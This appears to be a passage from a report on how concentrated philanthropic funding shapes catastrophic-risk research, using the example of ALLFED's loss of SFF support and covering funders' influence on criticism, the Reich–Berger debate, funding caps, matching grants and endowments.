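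Rethink Priorities, a research group, was among those that lost funding. One of its staff wrote in the thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that the foundation had supported much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. Whether each project survived then depended on whether another rich donor was interested in the subject. McCaleb's Navigation Fund agreed to keep the insect research going through 2026, but other animal projects had no secure funding. The group also seemed to have lost a good deal of funding for research on digital minds, though the writer was partly guessing.

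In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed itself, reopening to work on digital minds and saying it would consider more conservative AI policy work case by case. Sixteen months is a long time for a small team to wait, and researchers who had found other jobs by then might not come back.

### ALLFED loses its main funder

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) researches moving crops to warmer places, growing seaweed and making food in factories, in case soot blocks the sun or an attack shuts down electricity and industry. SFF supplied most of ALLFED's money for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that SFF would give it far less because the fund was shifting towards AI safety.

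ALLFED's co-founder asked the public for $800,000 to avoid cutting half its budget (Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*). Readers gave $100, NZ$1,000 and about $6,000. By November ALLFED had halved its team and its programmes, and it needed another $400,000 to keep the core staff for a year. Longview paid for a new policy project in the United States, but SFF's main round that year gave only $30,000.

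Open Philanthropy had never funded ALLFED. Denkenberger told a reader that its teams discussed the request after the appeal and decided that ALLFED didn't fit their programmes, and that nobody gave a direct reason for not funding it in earlier years. Without a reason, ALLFED couldn't tell whether to change its research, its staff or its application.

The cut did harm only if the work was worth funding, and outside evaluators disagree about its value. One study estimated that campaigns for better preparation against nuclear and volcanic winters are about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell-recommended charity. A researcher at Rethink Priorities estimated that a project to show that food production could expand quickly would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk it removed, with a 70% range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Another reviewer,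 Nuño Sempere, strongly disagreed with ALLFED's own estimates but found the case for an organisation in this area fairly solid. All three assessments come from a list that ALLFED selected for a fundraising post.

With estimates this loose, SFF could reasonably decide to stop funding ALLFED. But ALLFED describes itself as the only organisation devoted entirely to preventing a global collapse of food supplies. Half of its work ended when its main funder changed priorities, although the evidence about the work's value hadn't changed.

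### Whether donors narrowed the field

ALLFED's experience suggests that donors' preference for AI is leaving research on other risks short of money. Publication records offer a partial test. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a catalogue of academic work for every document that mentioned "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437, grouped those that cited the same sources, and discarded groups on unrelated subjects, such as the risk an illness poses to one person.

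AI's share of the documents didn't rise much. If donors had been pulling scholars towards AI for years, it should have risen while other shares fell. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but the proportions stayed fairly similar, with somewhat more variety in recent years. AI accounted for about a quarter, and climate change came a close second. Research on food after disasters became a separate group in 2015. Two of the nine authors worked at ALLFED and a third was Luke Kemp, a critic of the field's funders, so they had no obvious reason to play down a narrowing of the field.

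Their data end in July 2024, though, before ALLFED's cuts, and papers often appear a year or more after the grant that paid for them. The search also missed anyone who doesn't use the two phrases. Nuclear war has no group of its own, probably because its scholars had their own vocabulary decades before Bostrom coined "existential risk". The search would miss much technical AI safety research for the same reason.

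The subjects researchers publish on also depend only loosely on what funders support. AI received most of SFF's money in 2025 but was the subject of only a quarter of the papers in the years before. Universities and governments pay many of the scholars, who can keep writing about climate change whatever Tallinn prefers. Specialist institutes don't have that protection. A small group of authors wrote most of the papers on food after disasters, so cuts at ALLFED alone could noticeably reduce research on the subject.

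Florian Jehn, the lead author, was more pessimistic than the paper's findings. In a comment under his forum summary, also called *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, he described the paper as "a bit like a requiem to the field". He said every researcher outside AI he had recently discussed the field with was worried about its future. He feared that if AI turned out not to be dangerous within five years, most institutes studying other catastrophes would have closed by then.

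The causes differ by threat. MacArthur's exit removed much of the nuclear money, but the foundation didn't leave to fund AI. Open Philanthropy chose not to fill the gap, so donors who favour AI can take some responsibility for how long it has lasted but little for how it began. Climate change still attracts far more private money than AI safety, although only a small part of that money goes to studying civilisational collapse. NASA already pays for most of the search for asteroids.

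Researchers also change topics for reasons other than funding. In 2020 the number of papers on pandemics rose while the number in every other group fell or stayed the same, almost certainly because of Covid-19. Some of SFF's past grantees chose to move into AI. According to SFF's answers to applicants, reproduced by the grant-listing site Granted AI, its evaluators can support work outside Tallinn's priorities.

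A researcher who needs a grant has a reason to connect their work to AI, and it is hard to tell that motive from a sincere change of mind. In its appeals, ALLFED argued that AI could make nuclear war, engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids more likely, so food research also protects people from AI. The argument is plausible, but ALLFED would have had less reason to make it if donors had cared as much about volcanoes as about AI.

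Donors' preference for AI clearly caused ALLFED's crisis, but there is much less evidence that it changed what scholars wrote before 2024. Even if donors who think AI is by far the greatest danger are right to move money towards it, volcano research then depends on a few people's estimate of the risk from AI. SFF's separate 2026 round for climate change, with its own evaluators, is a modest correction, and it doesn't cover nuclear war or volcanoes.

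### Criticism and the fear of losing grants

*Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised the field's "techno-utopian approach" and argued for more diverse and democratic ways of studying risk. In an accompanying post, they wrote that some people had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that researchers who criticised central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

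Funders replied in the comments. Will MacAskill said he was sorry and invited critics to write to him for funding. Nick Beckstead, who would soon join him at the FTX Future Fund, promised not to hold such criticism against anyone in his decisions. A commenter writing for Open Philanthropy said that whoever gave the warnings hadn't spoken for the organization, and the head of EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds, offered to pay for critiques.

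These promises show that the funders didn't want to silence anyone, but a researcher who expects punishment may keep quiet even if no funder would punish her. One commenter stayed anonymous because they thought open disagreement would "probably destroy any prospects" of a job or a grant. Cremer and Kemp's post is good evidence that researchers were afraid, but weak evidence that funders retaliated, because it didn't name anyone who had lost a grant for criticising a funder.

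Some colleagues thought the paper was poor. A commenter, Rubi, wrote that it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, and that funders should eventually stop paying people who keep making bad arguments. Others replied that a funder can't easily tell a bad argument from one they dislike. Having more funders would also help with this. A single funder could reject a critic because of her opinions or the quality of her work, but poor work becomes a more likely explanation if ten independent funders reject her.

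According to *How democratic is effective altruism really*, Cremer later judged that she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting effective altruists to adopt her reforms. They had held an essay competition for criticism and left 253 comments on the paper, but she thought they had changed nothing important.

Habryka's exchange with Moskovitz is a counterexample. Habryka publicly told Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, that his grants, taken together, were quite bad for the world, and Moskovitz kept answering him. Two years later Moskovitz planned to give money through Habryka's Lightcone Commons. But Habryka had already lost his Open Philanthropy funding and had other backers, so he was unusually free to criticize Moskovitz. Moskovitz also accepted that his decisions had had a "chilling effect" on people at Open Philanthropy, although he hadn't intended one.

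Sincere agreement may suppress more criticism than fear does. In *On deference to funders*, someone who had worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism wrote that those inside it were unusually ready to adopt funders' opinions, while the others treated even a thoughtful foundation as an outsider whose money was useful. A director who believes her funder knows best won't notice its mistakes or feel silenced.

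Surveys could show how common these problems are. Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* describes the funder's own periodic survey, which grantees can answer anonymously. MacArthur has worked since 2016 with an outside organisation, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which conceals who gave which answer, and MacArthur's president has shared the results publicly (Palfrey 2020, *Grantee Feedback Improves Our Work*). Grantees have more reason to trust an outsider, and publication lets other people check whether the funder responds. But a specific complaint can identify its writer in a small field, and a survey of grantees leaves out people who never applied. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks researchers across the field whether they have held back criticism of a funder.

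### Reich and Berger on private power

Even a funder who welcomes criticism can ignore it. Rob Reich thinks this is a problem of democracy, and it was the main disagreement in his Asterisk debate with Berger.

Reich defines big philanthropy as the use of private assets to gain public influence. He argues that this is a form of power, which in a democracy deserves scrutiny rather than gratitude. The law adds to this power by giving donors tax breaks and letting their foundations last forever with little accountability. As an example, he described how Bill Gates watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising, liked it, and started a pilot in the United States. Reich said that he has ideas about schools too, but can't pay to try them out on other people's children.

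He doesn't want to abolish large foundations, because they can pay for long experiments that companies and elected politicians have little reason to try. When an experiment works, he thinks the donor should bring the evidence to the public or a legislature and ask them to take it over, which the public can refuse to do.

Berger sees a billionaire's gift as much like anyone else's, an attempt to bring about a personal idea of a good world. He thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves individuals too little freedom. His better argument is that even a perfectly working democracy would neglect people who can't vote in it, and farm animals as well. A malaria vaccine mostly helps poor people abroad, who can't vote in American elections and don't have enough money to interest drug companies. People who would move to a city if it built more homes can't vote in its council elections.

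Reich conceded that he had built his theory for a single democratic country and that it doesn't transfer easily to a world without a global government. But he didn't accept that self-expression can justify tax-subsidised power over a public institution such as a school system. Berger agreed that the American tax system favours rich donors too much. Someone in the top bracket gets a large subsidy for her gifts, while a taxpayer who doesn't itemise deductions gets none.

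Berger's argument seems to fit future generations ideally, since they have no votes and no money. But they can't object the way a poor country can refuse a vaccine, and nobody can ask people in 2200 whether a foundation has understood their interests. Reich warned that predictions about events centuries away are largely guesswork. Rules that a donor promotes for the sake of future generations also bind people alive today, who do have votes. Reich considers donors most dangerous when they try to change public policy, which several funders of AI safety do.

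Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of living citizens alone. If they are right, a donor can try to persuade those citizens and doesn't need to claim to speak for the unborn. The Nunn–Lugar programme comes close to what Reich wants, because foundations paid for the research and 86 senators voted for the bill. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise chose to pursue the AI control research that Redwood had started with private money. A donor who pays for political advertising also has to win over lawmakers, but she affects which arguments they and their voters hear.

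Asterisk and Reich both had connections to the subject of the debate. Asterisk receives money from Coefficient Giving, and Reich sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy became independent.

### What a dominant funder does well

A large funder with few decision-makers can act fast. Someone quoted in the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* guessed that traditional charitable funders take three to six months to decide, and that a funder that answers within a month is faster than about 95% of them. But the same person thought EA Funds was usually faster than Open Philanthropy, so a funder doesn't have to dominate a field to decide quickly.

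A better argument for concentrated funding is that a large funder can build more expertise. Coefficient can pay dozens of people to work on AI grants, including specialists in narrow technical subjects. Ten funders with a tenth of the money each would probably each hire a team of generalists, and all ten teams would read the same applications.

A single patron can also back ideas that a committee or an electorate would reject, as Open Philanthropy did with AI safety when most AI researchers weren't worried. The events of 2024 weaken this argument, because when one donor pays for nearly everything, people blame him for all of it, and each strange project hurts him more than it would hurt one donor among many. Moskovitz hoped that other funders would take on some of the subjects he dropped, partly because they would share the criticism and stress.

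A commenter in the same discussion argued that a dominant funder can also keep money away from harmful projects. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous experiment, then with ten funders who judge independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one approves it. Having more funders also helps good projects. If each funder has an even chance of overlooking a brilliant proposal, one funder misses half of them and ten miss about one in a thousand. Ten funders are therefore better for most research, where a bad grant only wastes money, but one cautious funder might be safer for work on dangerous viruses.

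### Caps and matching grants

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Suppose an institute limits Good Ventures to half its budget and has $1 million from other donors. It can then take only $1 million from Good Ventures, which is willing to give more. If a new donor gives $100,000, the institute can accept another $100,000 from Good Ventures, so its budget grows by $200,000.

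In general, if the cap is a share c of the budget, each outside dollar lets the large funder add c/(1 − c) dollars.

| Cap on the largest funder | Extra it can give per outside dollar | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Half | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Two-thirds | $2.00 | $3.00 |

This works only if the large funder wants to give more than the cap allows. If Good Ventures had planned to stop at $900,000, the new donor's $100,000 would add only $100,000. And if Good Ventures would otherwise have spent the extra money on a project nearly as good, drawing in that money adds little to what the new donor's own gift achieves.

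A cap that protects an institute from its largest funder also makes it more sensitive to losing other donors, because the doubling works in reverse. If an outside donor who gives $300,000 leaves, the institute must give up $300,000 from Good Ventures as well, or break its own rule.

If a 50% cap had applied everywhere in 2025, total AI safety funding would have fallen by 45%. The other funders in Manifund's table gave $157 million that year, so Coefficient could have given at most $157 million instead of $409 million. A cap can also hide dependence. An institute that got half its money from Coefficient and half from SFF's main round of 2026 would satisfy a 50% rule. But Moskovitz supplied 46% of that round, so he and Cari Tuna could be paying for about 73% of the institute.

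Funders can also make the match explicit. Coefficient has occasionally offered a dollar for every dollar that a grantee raises elsewhere, to encourage more donors, and SFF made $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations conditional in this way. Small matches do less. In late 2025 a group of donors offered to match gifts to ALLFED up to $20,000, but even if the public gave the full amount, ALLFED would have had only $40,000, a tenth of what it needed. The donors would otherwise have given their money to other causes, so the match was genuine, but it moved money between charities without adding much to the total.

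### Endowments, regranting and government money

An endowment protects an institute from a donor's change of mind, because the donor can't take it back, but it is very expensive. At a return of 5% after inflation, the $400,000 a year that ALLFED wanted for its core staff would require $8 million, or twenty years of that budget at once. A donor who thinks the next ten years will decide humanity's future has little reason to endow an institute. Ford gave Cornell an endowment in 1978. Szombatfalvy endowed a whole foundation, and no outsider can now make it reconsider a bad strategy.

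Regranting doesn't change where the money comes from. Habryka wanted to go further, and had worked on SFF's system and then on Lightspeed Grants partly so that donors other than Tallinn could use them. He said Open Philanthropy discouraged this work and, after a six-month delay, declined to fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. A commenter thought Tallinn was the natural funder, since a project that runs on Open Philanthropy's money isn't really independent of it. Moskovitz agreed that the field had lost valuable time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". Lightcone Commons is the fullest trial of Habryka's idea so far.

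Only governments could replace a funder of Coefficient's size many times over. They can also pay for subjects that private donors have neglected. According to Jehn and colleagues, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led RAND to assess six threats for the United States: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. A private funder who ranked those threats by urgency might never have paid for work on supervolcanoes or on asteroids and comets.

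Government funding also depends on politics, so an institute that criticises official policy can't count on it. Governments can withdraw their money as suddenly as a billionaire can. After the American foreign-aid cuts of 2025, ALLFED found that some of the donors it might have approached were busy trying to replace the lost aid.
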